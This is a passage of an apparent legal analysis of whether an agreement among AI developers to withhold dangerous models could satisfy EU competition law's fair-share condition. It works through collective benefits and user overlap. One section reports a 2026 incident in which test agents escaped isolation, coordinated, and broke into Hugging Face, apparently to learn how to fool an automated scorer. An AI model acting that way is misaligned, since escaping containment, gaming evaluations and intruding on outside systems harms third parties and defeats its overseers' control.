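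On the UK Supreme Court's approach, the agreement could meet the efficiency condition with 9.75 billion euros of gains and still fail the fair-share condition, because users would be 750 million euros worse off and the 6 billion that goes to non-users would not offset that loss. If the banking benefit were worth 25 euros to each resident instead of 20, users would break even and the agreement could pass on the same-consumer reading. On the same-market reading, the improvement in AI products would still have to be worth 30 euros per user, six times the assumed amount.

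The result for the same-consumer reading follows the airline case, where the Commission counted only the gains of people in the harmed group. A strict application of paragraph 43 would be worse for the developers. Only a third of the bank customers in the example are users, so a court might conclude that the two groups are not substantially the same and disregard the whole banking benefit, including the part that goes to users.

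The gateway reading is also difficult to satisfy, because the developers would have to prove that better AI products give users an appreciable gain. The Court of Justice did not say in the Mastercard case how large an appreciable gain must be. A gain of 5 euros against a loss of 30 might be enough, but the developers would need more than a plausible theory to prove it. The UK Supreme Court required robust analysis and cogent empirical evidence from the card companies, which had far more data about their fees than anyone has about accidents that a joint AI test would prevent.

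### Whether catastrophic risk belongs to any market

In the Mastercard case, the connected market was one in which banks competed for cardholders, whose demand for cards affected merchants. A lower chance that someone uses AI to cause a pandemic does not fit that description, because nobody sells that protection to individual customers and a person cannot get more of it by paying more. Taken literally, even the gateway reading might therefore exclude the benefit that the developers care about most.

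Developers could try to divide the benefit among markets that a catastrophe would disrupt. A pandemic would overwhelm hospitals, close restaurants and raise the cost of life insurance, and the General Court's broad wording covers improvements to any service. This approach would count some of the avoided economic damage but much less of the value that people place on staying alive. The connection might also be too remote, because the European Commission normally requires a direct causal link between the agreement and the benefit, and withholding an AI model would affect insurance premiums only indirectly.

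Lower catastrophic risk could also be treated as an improvement in the quality of AI products. A model that cannot help anyone create a dangerous virus is, in a sense, a safer product. But unlike a driver who decides against a safer tyre, a subscriber who cancels an AI assistant loses none of the protection. It is therefore difficult to say that the subscription provides that protection, although the subscriber benefits from the agreement.

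The developers' best argument starts with the text of the Treaty, which does not mention connected markets. The courts discussed markets because the companies before them were claiming benefits to services that people bought. If the purpose of the fair-share condition is to compensate the people who bear the harm, a user who is less likely to die in a pandemic has benefited, even if nobody sells that protection. This argument is consistent with the same-consumer reading, but only the users' own share of the protection counts under it.

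A court could object that counting benefits in another market detaches the Article 101(3) exception from competition. In the 2004 Guidelines, the European Commission says that the competition rules protect competition on the market, and that other Treaty goals count only if they fit within the exception's four conditions. The developers would therefore have to present the lower risk as technical or economic progress that benefits their consumers, not just as a contribution to public health.

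EU law has a way to consider public-interest goals without this exercise. In the football case, the Court of Justice of the European Union recalled that some restrictions fall outside Article 101(1) if they are necessary for a legitimate aim and go no further than they need to. Anti-doping rules qualified partly because they protect athletes' health. However, agreements that by their nature have the object of restricting competition cannot qualify, and the developers' promise may be one of them. Good intentions would not be decisive, because companies can pursue a legitimate aim through an agreement that still has an anticompetitive object.

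No court is known to have decided whether the Mastercard reasoning applies to a benefit that nobody buys or sells. However, the Commission's 2023 Guidelines extend the rule on related markets to such benefits by analogy.

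## The Commission's 2023 test for benefits to society

The extension is in section 9.4.3 of the 2023 Guidelines, in the chapter on sustainability agreements. The European Commission begins that chapter with the problem of externalities, such as pollution. It regards public policy and regulation as the main remedy, but accepts that companies may cooperate to deal with harm the law does not fully address (paragraph 520). According to European Sources Online, the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 21 July 2023, and lawyers cite it by that version's paragraph numbers.

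Full compensation still applies (paragraph 569). What the Commission added is a wider account of what can count as a benefit to consumers.

### Three kinds of benefit

An individual use value benefit comes from the product itself. The Commission's examples include organic vegetables that taste better and concentrated detergent that costs less because it needs smaller bottles. The AI equivalent is an assistant that invents fewer facts or leaks less private data. The 5 euros a year that each user gained from better AI products in the hypothetical agreement is this type of benefit.

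An individual non-use value benefit is the value a customer places on a product's effect on other people. Someone may choose a washing liquid because it pollutes the water less, even though it cleans no better than its rivals. A subscriber might also pay more for an AI assistant that refuses to help a stalker find a victim. The Commission measures this benefit by what the subscriber would pay for the refusal, even if the refusal is worth far more to the victim.

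AI fits this category less neatly than washing liquid does. The European Commission has in mind the effects of customers' own consumption, such as washing liquid that goes down the buyer's drain, whereas the danger from a powerful AI model comes mostly from what other people do with it. The Commission's furniture example is closer to the AI case. Some buyers pay extra for sustainably grown wood because they want to stop deforestation, and a subscriber may similarly want to avoid helping to fund dangerous models.

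Collective benefits are gains to a wider section of society that occur whether or not individual customers value them. A subscriber who has never thought about bioterrorism is still safer if AI developers make it harder. Voluntary purchases rarely produce such gains, because a customer who pays extra for a cleaner technology receives only a tiny part of the benefit. The same customer may be better off if everyone has to pay. The Commission therefore accepts that an agreement to phase out a polluting technology may be necessary.

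Parties may rely on one kind of benefit or combine them (paragraph 590). For example, a joint test might stop a model that gives dangerous medical advice and also helps criminals break into hospital computers. Users would get more reliable advice and safer hospitals, and some would also value the protection of other patients. The developers would have to avoid counting the same gain twice. If a user would pay 10 euros for the test, part of that amount may be for their own protection, which the collective benefit already includes.

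### What the parties must show

Paragraph 587 sets four requirements for collective benefits. The parties must:

1. describe the benefits clearly and provide evidence that they have occurred or are likely to occur;
2. define clearly who the beneficiaries are;
3. show that these beneficiaries include the consumers in the relevant market, or at least overlap substantially with them; and
4. demonstrate that the consumers' share of the collective benefits, together with any individual benefits they receive, outweighs the harm they suffer.

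The first requirement is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. An AI-assisted pandemic may be unlikely in any given year, with or without the agreement, so the developers could not show that they are likely to prevent one. They would do better to describe the benefit as a lower risk, since people benefit as soon as the risk falls. Suppose the joint test cuts the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Every resident is then safer that year, even though there would most probably have been no pandemic anyway. People buy insurance for a similar reason. The Commission did not need to address this point because its examples involve ongoing harm such as pollution.

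The European Commission gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. If no data allow a quantitative analysis, it will consider other evidence of a positive impact on consumers in the relevant market, as long as the impact is clearly identifiable and more than marginal (paragraph 589). This flexibility is useful for AI safety, where reliable numbers are scarce. But the fourth requirement still applies, and evidence that users are somewhat safer would not establish that their safety is worth more than the 4.5 billion euros a year they lose.

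The second requirement is easy to meet when the danger is local. If a test stops a model that would have helped someone shut down a city's water supply, the beneficiaries are the people who live and work in that city. Protection against a pandemic benefits everyone in the world, so the developers would have to explain how users in the EU fit into that group.

### Cleaner fuel and sustainable cotton

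In paragraph 585, the Commission uses drivers who buy less polluting fuel to illustrate when consumers share in a collective benefit. These drivers are also citizens who breathe cleaner air. If the drivers substantially overlap with the citizens who benefit, the cleaner air can count towards consumers' fair share, provided that it compensates the drivers for their losses.

Suppose a country has 50 million residents, of whom 30 million are drivers. Oil companies agree to sell only a cleaner fuel, which costs each driver 50 euros more a year, or 1.5 billion euros in total. The cleaner air is worth 40 euros a year to each resident. The benefit is 2 billion euros for the whole country but only 1.2 billion for drivers, which is 300 million less than their extra cost. If drivers would also pay an average of 15 euros each to spare other people the pollution, they gain a further 450 million euros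 in individual non-use value benefits. Their total benefits of 1.65 billion euros then exceed their extra cost, so the agreement passes.

In the cotton example, by contrast, consumers buy clothes made from cotton that needs less fertiliser and water, but the environmental benefits arise only where the cotton grows. The European Commission considers it unlikely that the buyers and the beneficiaries overlap substantially. The benefits can therefore count only to the extent that buyers would pay more for such clothes. If a shirt costs 2 euros more and buyers on average value the better farming at 1 euro, the agreement fails the test, however much the farming region gains.

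Many AI safety benefits resemble the cleaner air example, because users in the EU depend on the same power grids and hospitals as their neighbours and would face the same pandemic. Other benefits are closer to the cotton example. If developers agreed not to supply surveillance tools to repressive governments outside Europe, the people who escaped surveillance would mostly live elsewhere, and users in the EU would benefit only through their concern for those people.

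### Why a collective benefit often needs wide coverage

The European Commission observes in paragraph 586 that an agreement often has to cover much of the market to produce any collective benefit. If only two of ten washing-machine manufacturers stop making their more polluting models, self-interested customers can buy similar ones from the other eight, and pollution hardly falls.

Coverage matters even more for agreements to prevent AI misuse. A washing-machine agreement with incomplete coverage still reduces pollution if some customers stay with the cleaner brands, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model. If the four developers withhold every dangerous model and a fifth company releases one, including as a download that anyone can run, the criminal uses that model and much of the protection disappears.

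By contrast, preventing accidents makes the public safer whatever other developers do, for example when a developer's own agents become less likely to escape from a test and break into another company's systems. The four developers could therefore claim a greater benefit from preventing accidents than from preventing misuse, unless they can show that no outside model of similar capability is available. They would have to keep checking that this was still true, because a new rival could greatly reduce the benefit of preventing misuse while their customers still faced delays.

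The Commission notes that low coverage also reduces the harm to competition, because customers who dislike the agreement can go elsewhere. Wide coverage increases both the benefit and the harm, and makes the condition on remaining competition harder to meet. Even so, the Commission accepts that an agreement may cover an entire industry if the parties still compete vigorously on at least one important parameter, such as price.

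### From connected markets to society at large

The legal basis for counting collective benefits is weaker than the test's detail suggests. In paragraph 583, the European Commission repeats the rule on related markets and cites the Mastercard judgment among its authorities. In paragraph 584, it extends that rule "by analogy" to collective benefits outside the relevant market, but cites no judgment for doing so.

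The extension changes the rule in two ways. It no longer requires a second market, since nobody buys or sells clean air. It also no longer requires the consumers to be substantially the same people as the beneficiaries, as long as they substantially overlap with them "or form part of" them. The second change would be very generous on its own, since any group of consumers forms part of society, but the Commission limits it by counting only the benefits that the consumers themselves receive.

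The purpose of the fair-share condition supports the analogy. If cleaner fuel saves a driver 40 euros on engine repairs, that saving can count towards the driver's fair share even though repairs are a separate market. It would be odd to ignore a health improvement worth the same amount to the driver merely because clean air is not sold on a market.

The Commission also had some earlier practice to draw on. In 1999, it exempted an agreement between manufacturers of domestic appliances to stop producing and importing washing machines in certain energy categories. *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* (Colangelo, 2024) describes this as an often-quoted example of reading Article 101(3) to allow for broader considerations. But the decision was the Commission's own and came before the 2004 Guidelines, so it shows more about what the Commission has been willing to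 accept than about what a court would accept.

Other parts of the Treaty help somewhat. Colangelo points to Article 11, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies. That supports the fuel example but does little for AI safety. If their agreement reduces the risk of pandemics or attacks on hospitals, developers could instead rely on Article 168, which requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies. Whichever article they rely on, the developers would still have to prove that users are among the people who gain.

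A court bound by the Mastercard judgment might accept only part of the Commission's test. Under paragraph 590 of the 2023 Guidelines, collective benefits may be enough on their own in some cases, but paragraph 242 of the judgment suggests that the parties must also prove an appreciable advantage in the harmed market.

Suppose the developers' agreement does nothing to improve AI products but lowers catastrophic risk by an amount worth 35 euros a year to each user. Users gain 5.25 billion euros and lose 4.5 billion, so the agreement passes the fourth requirement. But it fails on a strict reading of Mastercard, because there is no gain in the market for AI products. The developers could rely on the same-consumer reading, because the same users bear the harm and receive the benefit. That is a good argument, but a court could still reject it because of the words "in particular" in paragraph 242.

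The objection largely disappears if the products also improve. Suppose users gain 5 euros from better products and 30 euros from lower catastrophic risk. The total is still 35 euros, but the developers can point to a gain in the harmed market, if a court regards 5 euros as appreciable. A court would probably accept collective benefits to users to supplement that gain, but whether it would accept them alone is much less certain. Developers should therefore collect evidence of product improvements even if they consider them a minor part of the case.

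National authorities knew the point was unsettled. Linklaters' *Baby steps* reports that Martijn Snoep, then president of the Dutch authority, was willing to bring a sustainability test case to the EU courts to settle it. No such case is known to have produced a ruling on collective benefits.

### Whether Chapter 9 covers AI safety

Chapter 9 applies to agreements between competitors that pursue a sustainability objective. The European Commission defines such objectives broadly in paragraph 517, listing addressing climate change, upholding human rights, fostering resilient infrastructure and innovation, and ensuring animal welfare, among others. AI safety is not on the list, which the Commission explicitly describes as incomplete.

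The best argument for including AI safety is that sustainable development means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. An AI-assisted pandemic could seriously damage that ability. A test that protects power grids also fits the words "resilient infrastructure" quite well. The Commission also refers to the United Nations' sustainable development goals, one of whose targets is to strengthen countries' capacity to manage national and global health risks.

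The Commission did not confine its sustainability chapter to natural resources, as its inclusion of human rights and animal welfare shows. There is still some force in the objection that AI safety falls outside the chapter. The Commission's definition is about consuming and using resources, and its worked examples concern subjects such as packaging, wages, food and energy. If preventing any serious harm to society counted as sustainability, the category would have almost no limit. The UK competition authority's guidance is narrower. It covers only environmental sustainability, according to Colangelo, and would exclude most AI safety agreements.

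Legal scholars have begun to apply the chapter to digital industries. Poscic, Martinovic and Krnetic Blecic (2026) examine how companies can combine digital technology with sustainability while complying with competition law. But using AI to save energy is an easier case than withholding AI to prevent harm. An agreement to protect infrastructure or public health would probably qualify. One to prevent AI systems from escaping human control would be less certain to qualify, and the developers would need to connect it to specific kinds of damage.

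Coming under the chapter can help the parties to an agreement. If they show that its main object is a sustainability objective, and this raises reasonable doubt that the agreement is anticompetitive by its very nature, the European Commission will examine its actual effects (paragraph 534). Parties who use sustainability to disguise a limit on output or innovation do not benefit from this rule.

Some sustainability standards also benefit from a "soft safe harbour", meaning that the Commission considers them unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. Among other conditions, the standard must either cause no significant price increase or loss of quality, or involve companies with a combined share of no more than 20% of any affected market. The four developers would meet neither alternative, because their agreement makes users pay more and wait longer, and they hold most of the market. Their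 promise to withhold models might also count as a limit on output, which would disqualify the agreement as a standard. A lighter standard, under which developers test their models and publish the results but remain free to release them, might qualify even if the whole industry adopted it, and the fair-share condition would then be unlikely to matter.

If a court decided that AI safety was not a sustainability objective, the developers would lose these advantages and could rely less confidently on the text of the Guidelines. They could still argue that collective benefits count, because the European Commission applies the same four conditions to sustainability agreements as to any others, and the rule on related markets comes from the 2004 Guidelines, which apply to every industry. That rule gives no reason to count cleaner air towards a driver's compensation but not a lower risk of dying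 in a pandemic towards an AI user's.

### How the final text differs from the 2022 draft

The European Commission's March 2022 draft already contained the three kinds of benefit, the fuel and cotton examples and the reasoning by analogy. The clearest change is in the fourth requirement. The draft required the parties to show what part of the collective benefits went to consumers in the relevant market, whereas the final text requires them to show that this part, together with any individual benefits, outweighs the harm to those consumers.

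In the final version, the Commission mostly moved an existing requirement into the list, so the change is less strict than it looks. The draft already stated in a separate paragraph that collective benefits counted only if they were significant enough to compensate the consumers. Developers who read only the draft's list might have thought that calculating the users' share would suffice, and the final version prevents that misunderstanding.

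The draft described consumers as direct or indirect "users" of the products, but the European Commission changed "users" to "customers" in the final text. The change makes the narrower wording slightly harder to dismiss as accidental. The final text also adds passages on benefits that arrive late and a caution about benefits dispersed across a large section of society.

Gassler (2023), in *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines*, concluded that the Commission had not fundamentally changed its position, despite criticism that the draft was too cautious. Gassler says that benefits to a wider section of society can form part of the assessment but cannot offset the harm. This is right about gains to non-users, but the users' own share of a collective benefit can offset the harm to them, which is the main reason the category of collective benefits is useful to AI developers.

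Gassler also notes an addition that may soften the Commission's approach. Agreements that aim solely to ensure compliance with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty fall outside Article 101 if a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced those requirements. If a treaty required a specific safety test before the release of powerful AI models and a signatory state had not fully implemented or enforced that requirement, developers could agree to comply with it without having to show a fair share for users. A general treaty commitment to safe AI would be too vague to qualify.

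### How the Commission has used the test

As of December 2026, no decision or informal guidance letter is known to have applied the four requirements for collective benefits. According to De Brauw (2025), companies appear to have submitted no sustainability plans for review for almost three years after the Commission revised its notice on informal guidance in 2022. The Commission issued its first two letters under that notice on 9 July 2025.

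One letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk Group. It concerned a plan to speed up the switch from diesel to electric container-handling equipment in EU ports (CDE Almería, *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*). The operators wanted to buy equipment jointly and set technical standards for it (MLex, *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan*, 2025).

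Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission Issues Informal Guidance on a Sustainability Agreement* identifies this letter as the first time the Commission applied Article 101 to a sustainability agreement after adopting the 2023 Guidelines. The Commission had no concerns provided that each operator stayed free to buy equipment independently and that the operators capped the volume of pooled demand and strictly limited exchanges of sensitive information. Because the plan raised no concerns with these safeguards, the Commission did not need to weigh cleaner air against harm to the ports' customers.

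The other letter concerned a group of car companies that planned to negotiate patent licences together. Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025) reports that this plan raised no Article 101 concerns either. De Brauw also mentions a formal 2025 opinion on an agricultural agreement, but agriculture has a special exclusion from Article 101. That exclusion depends on whether the restrictions are indispensable to a sustainability standard stricter than the law requires, so the opinion is not a precedent for the fair-share condition.

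National authorities have started to adopt the concept in their own guidance. The Belgian authority counts collective benefits as consumer benefits even when they reach a wider group, according to Lexgo's *New Belgian antitrust guidelines on sustainability agreements*. That suggests the concept is gaining acceptance, but another authority's guidance does not show how to measure such benefits or how a court would treat them.

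The port letter is most useful to laboratories that want to cooperate but stay independent. They could share the cost of test equipment and agree on how to run a test, while each company still decides what to release. The four developers' promise removes that freedom, so a request for guidance on it would probably require the Commission to weigh collective benefits for the first time. The Commission said in 2023 that it would provide more guidance on measuring such benefits once it had enough experience with concrete cases. Until then, the developers would have to choose their own method and be prepared to defend it in court.

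## Do AI users overlap enough with the people protected?

Before the four developers measure a collective benefit, they have to show that it counts at all. The 2023 Guidelines require users to overlap substantially with the people who benefit, or to form part of them, but set no percentage. "Overlap" could refer to either of two ratios:

- Reach is the share of users who benefit.
- User share is the share of beneficiaries who are users.

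Suppose the joint test lowers the risk of a catastrophe that threatens all 450 million EU residents. All 150 million users benefit, so the reach is 100%. They are a third of the people protected, so the user share is 33%.

Suppose the developers agree on a safeguard that saves 2 million people a year from identity theft, 1.2 million of them users. The user share is 60%, but the reach is only 0.8%, because the other 148.8 million users are no better off. This case looks stronger than the catastrophe case if user share is what matters, but weaker if reach is.

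### Why reach matters more

The words "form part of" suggest that overlap means reach, the share of users who benefit. If users form part of the beneficiaries, every user benefits and the reach is 100%. The user share, meaning the share of beneficiaries who are users, can still be tiny, just as the residents of one street are a tiny part of Europe's population. The European Commission would have had no reason to add these words if it had wanted a high user share. "Substantially overlap" still has a purpose on this reading because it covers agreements that benefit most users but not all, such as an agreement to sell a cleaner fuel that improves the air only in cities, where 80% of its buyers live.

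The purpose of the fair-share condition also favours asking whether protection reaches users, rather than what share of the people protected are users. Protection worth 35 euros to a user is worth the same whether or not it also protects the neighbours. If the law required users to be a large share of the people protected, an agreement would become harder to justify as it protected more non-users, which would be a strange result for a rule about benefits to society.

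The argument for user share comes from the older rule on related markets, which requires the harmed and benefiting consumers to be "substantially the same". Two groups are substantially the same only if both ratios are high. The Commission relaxed that rule by analogy, and a court that rejected the relaxation would probably find a user share of 33% too low. The developers therefore can't ignore user share, even if the text of the 2023 Guidelines supports their position.

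Relying on reach can also exclude a benefit that leaves users better off as a group. If each identity theft costs the victim 5,000 euros, the safeguard is worth 6 billion euros a year to users, against their loss of 4.5 billion. That net gain is all that *Asnef-Equifax* requires, yet a reach of 0.8% seems to rule the benefit out. If the same protection came from the product itself, for example because assistants stopped leaking their own customers' details, it would be an individual use value benefit and the overlap requirement would not apply. The developers could argue that low reach should not matter when the total gain to users is clearly large enough. The wording of the requirement does not support that argument, though, and a court might find the requirement reasonable when 99% of users would be paying for the safety of the other 1%.

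### The footnote and the washing machines

The European Commission's two statements about benefits that reach most of society seem to conflict. In footnote 410, it warns that overlap is less likely to be substantial when collective benefits are "dispersed among a large section of society". That is worrying for AI developers, since few benefits are more dispersed than a lower risk of catastrophe. But in its washing-machine example, the Commission counts benefits to the whole population because buyers make up the overwhelming majority of it.

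In the example, manufacturers covering almost the entire market agree to phase out the three least efficient of eight energy categories within two years. Those machines account for about 35% of sales, and people who would have bought one pay at least 40 to 70 euros more for a better model. The manufacturers had already tried advertising, but many buyers found it hard to weigh a higher price today against lower bills later. The average buyer recovers the extra cost through savings on electricity and water within one to two years, and the overwhelming majority do so within four years, while the machines last at least five.

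Buyers as a group therefore gain overall even without the environmental benefits. The Commission then adds the benefits of less air and water pollution, except where other rules, such as the EU's cap on carbon emissions, already deal with the problem. Because these benefits do not change the outcome, the example is weak evidence of how much overlap is enough when an agreement depends on them.

The two passages can be reconciled by reading both as remarks about the share of beneficiaries who are users, but that reading gives the words "form part of" no effect, and the Commission attached the footnote to the requirement that contains them. On that reading, most products would fall short because their buyers are a small minority of society, and so would usually be a small minority of the people who gain from a widely dispersed benefit. Washing machines are an exception because almost every household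 has one. AI users, at a third of residents, would probably be too small a share.

The footnote could instead be about how many people a benefit reaches. Suppose cleaner rivers benefit 40% of a country's residents, scattered across all regions. If a product's buyers are a typical cross-section of the country, only about 40% of them benefit, which may not be substantial. The problem disappears when a benefit reaches everybody, because every buyer then benefits. This reading fits the footnote well, but it does not explain why the Commission mentioned that washing-machine buyers are an overwhelming majority, since they would all breathe cleaner air even if they were a small minority.

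That remark makes more sense as a point about quantity. Only the buyers' part of the benefit counts towards their compensation, so more of the total counts when buyers make up more of the population. The footnote may reflect the same concern, that a benefit spread across society leaves little for the people who pay for it. On this reading, the share of the population that uses AI would affect how much of the total benefit the developers can count, but not whether they can count any.

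This last reading is the most convincing because it gives every passage some meaning, although the footnote refers to overlap and not to amounts. The footnote is only a statement about likelihood, so evidence that every user benefits should be enough to answer it. But Colangelo concludes that the Commission cautiously confirmed its traditional stance in this chapter, so developers cannot count on the Commission to read "form part of" as generously as they would.

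The table compares the AI cases with the Commission's examples. The user shares for washing machines and fuel are assumptions because the Commission gives no figures.

| Case | Reach | User share |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machines | 100% | 90% |
| Cleaner fuel | 100% | 60% |
| Sustainable cotton | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| AI catastrophe | 100% | 33% |
| AI identity theft | 0.8% | 60% |

The Commission is willing to count the benefits in the first two cases but doubts it could count them in the third. None of its examples has both full reach and a user share as low as AI's.

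### How many people in the EU use AI

The latest EU-wide figures are in Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). In 2025, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. The rate was highest in Denmark (48%), Estonia and Malta (both 47%) and lowest in Romania (18%), Italy (20%) and Bulgaria (23%). The rate varied even more by age, from 64% among people aged 16 to 24 to 7% among those aged 65 to 74. Among people aged 25 to 64, it was 33%, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal.

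These figures are already out of date. In France, where use was close to the EU average in 2025, the share of people aged 15 and over who use AI rose from 33.6% to 48.9% in a year (Vie publique's *Internet et IA*). In Latvia, 58.2% of internet users now use AI, up 23.1 percentage points (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026)). The share tripled among those aged 65 to 74, but only to 18.4%. Economists at the European Central Bank found that the share of euro-area employees using AI at work doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026 (The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026)).

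About three-quarters of the EU's 450 million residents are aged 16 to 74. A rate of 33% means roughly 110 million users, and a rate like France's in 2026 would mean about 165 million. The hypothetical 150 million is a reasonable figure for the end of 2026, although not all of these people use products from the four developers. Even 165 million is only 37% of all residents, far from the overwhelming majority in the washing-machine example. The share may remain below that level for some time, because 64% of non-users in Eurostat's 2025 survey said they did not need AI.

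### What indirect use adds

Companies that buy AI are users themselves, and some of their customers are indirect users. According to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat data, 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023. The national figures for 2026 are mostly higher. Germany's rate rose from 26% to 37% in a year (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and Finland's rose by 17 percentage points to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). Latvia's was only 18.5% (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

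The share of people who deal with a company that uses AI is higher than the share of companies that use it, because large companies use AI most and have the most customers. In Latvia, 62.9% of large companies used AI, compared with 15.3% of small ones. If a country's main banks, insurers and phone companies all use AI, almost every adult is a customer of at least one company that does.

Much business use of AI never reaches the customer in a recognisable form, so it does not make almost every adult an indirect user. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports that 67% of French companies with at least 20 employees use generative AI, but mostly in a limited or experimental way. Most rely on general tools for work such as administration and sales.

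The French companies also do not expect AI to lower their prices significantly over the next three years. If they are right, a delay in AI progress would probably have little effect on what their customers pay, and most of those customers would have little to be compensated for. Indirect use could raise the number of users well above 165 million, but the company figures do not show by how much. Developers would need evidence about particular services, such as how many people use an AI assistant provided by their bank or city.

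The developers should also count the same people when they calculate gains and losses. If they add bank customers to the users, the user share rises, but they must then include whatever those customers lose.

### Victims and people at risk

The overlap test's result can depend on how the developers describe the beneficiaries. In the identity theft example, they could say that the safeguard benefits the 2 million people who would have become victims, or everyone who might have become one. The safeguard lowers average risk by 0.8 percentage points for users and by about 0.27 points for non-users, since 800,000 of the 300 million non-users would have been victims. Under the second description, the reach is 100% instead of 0.8% if every user faced some risk.

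Lowering each user's chance of losing 5,000 euros by 0.8 percentage points is worth 40 euros per user, or the same 6 billion euros in total. The second description is fair if nobody can predict who the victims will be, but not if the risk falls on a group that the developers could have identified in advance, such as politicians or the customers of one bank.

The overlap also depends on geography. If the test protected only Romania's power grid and 3 million users lived there, it would reach 2% of users. If it made an attack less likely on every grid in the EU, all users would benefit, even though any single attack might affect only one country.

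The overlap is easiest to show for catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A pandemic started with the help of AI, or an AI system outside human control that disrupted food and power supplies, would threaten users and non-users alike. But a new virus might be most dangerous to people over 65, few of whom use AI, so the average user might gain less from protection than the average resident. Every user would still benefit, and the valuation of that benefit should account for the difference.

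### The break-in at Hugging Face

Intrusions into outside systems are harder, because the victim is often a particular company. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

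According to OpenAI, the agents used login details that customers of Hugging Face and other services had accidentally exposed online. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Dubach (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had reached five customer datasets that appeared related to the test.

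An agreement that prevented such a break-in would do well on two of the Commission's requirements, because the developers could point to harm that had actually happened and could name the beneficiaries. Its overlap would be weak, whereas an agreement on catastrophic risk would have strong overlap but little past harm to point to. If 1.5 million of the 150 million users had a Hugging Face account, the reach would be 1%, although the user share would be close to 100% because nearly all account holders probably use AI.

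The developers would reply that the next target could be anyone, so safer testing protects every user who depends on online services. METR's finding about the agents' motive weakens this argument because it suggests that the danger was greatest for companies with some connection to AI testing. But the agents also got into services other than Hugging Face, and agents with a different task might have had a reason to attack a hospital or a bank. The developers would need evidence about the range of likely targets.

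The hypothetical agreement would not have prevented this incident, because it restricts the release of models and these agents escaped during a test. Testing more models for dangerous abilities could make such accidents more likely if developers did not contain the agents properly. Common rules on isolating agents during tests would address the problem more directly. They would also harm users much less than delaying the release of models, so a smaller benefit would compensate users for it.

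Break-ins also matter because many users are companies. The hypothetical counts only residents, but a business that pays for AI is also a consumer. In the football judgment, the Court of Justice required courts to examine the benefit to each category of user. Better protection against break-ins benefits businesses directly, so it could help the developers satisfy a court that looks at businesses separately.

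### Sexual deepfakes and elections

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images or videos of real people, and the victims are mostly women and girls. Suppose the developers agree on a safeguard that stops their models from producing such images, and that it benefits only women. In 2025, 30% of women and 35% of men in the EU used generative AI, according to Eurostat. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the safeguard would reach about 46% of users. No known decision settles whether slightly less than half is substantial. The developers could correctly add that men face some risk too, which would raise the reach, but the average benefit per user would still be low.

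Young women are probably at greater risk than older women, and young people are much more likely to use AI, so many of the people protected would be users. But men and older women who use the products would still gain little. The developers might do better to ask how much users value the safeguard for other people's sake. That would make it an individual non-use value benefit, which avoids the overlap requirement.

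The overlap is easier to show for elections, because a manipulated election affects everyone who lives under the resulting government, including people who did not vote. If the developers prevented their models from running fake grassroots campaigns anywhere in the EU, every user there would live in a country with better-protected elections. A safeguard for a single national election would benefit only the users in that country.

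The developers would find it difficult to show that the benefit is real and that users as a group share it. They would have to prove that manipulation would otherwise have had some effect, which is hard even after an election. Supporters of the candidate the manipulation would have helped may not feel that they gained from its absence. A good answer is that everybody benefits from elections they can trust, but this is a political argument, and a competition authority might hesitate to put a value on it. Because companies do not vote, business users also gain less clearly here than from protection against break-ins.

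### Beneficiaries outside the EU

Much of the benefit of safer AI would go to people outside the EU. Their gains do not compensate users in the EU, as in the cotton example. In another example from the European Commission, firms that sell clothing in the EU agree to buy only from producers that pay a minimum wage. The agreement covers 85% of the clothing sold in the EU, and textile workers in developing countries earn on average 20% more. The Commission has no objection, but only because the effect on clothing prices is indistinguishable from zero. The agreement therefore does not restrict competition under Article 101(1), and nobody has to weigh the workers' gains against harm to shoppers.

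AI developers could use the same route for safeguards that mainly protect people outside the EU. If they agreed on a filter that stopped their models from helping to identify dissidents in repressive countries, and it had no noticeable effect on prices or quality in the EU, the fair-share condition might never apply.

Risks that threaten the whole world are different, because users in the EU are among the people protected. The 150 million users are about 2% of the world's population, so the user share is very low, but the reach is 100%. The Commission lists addressing climate change among the objectives of sustainability agreements, although EU residents are less than 6% of the people who would benefit from a more stable climate. If a collective benefit required a high user share, a more stable climate could never count as one, and the Commission can hardly have intended that.

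The market can also extend beyond the EU. Norway is not a member, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose rules on agreements between companies mirror Article 101. In 2026, 69% of Norway's residents aged 16 to 79 used AI, one of the highest shares in Europe (NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026)).

Developers sell much the same models everywhere, so an authority might define the market as worldwide. Customers in India or Brazil would then be consumers in the relevant market, with gains and losses of their own. An authority would probably still focus on customers in Europe, because Article 101 protects competition within the EU's internal market. Developers would be unwise to rely on gains to customers elsewhere to offset losses to users in the EU.

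## Do users gain more than they lose?

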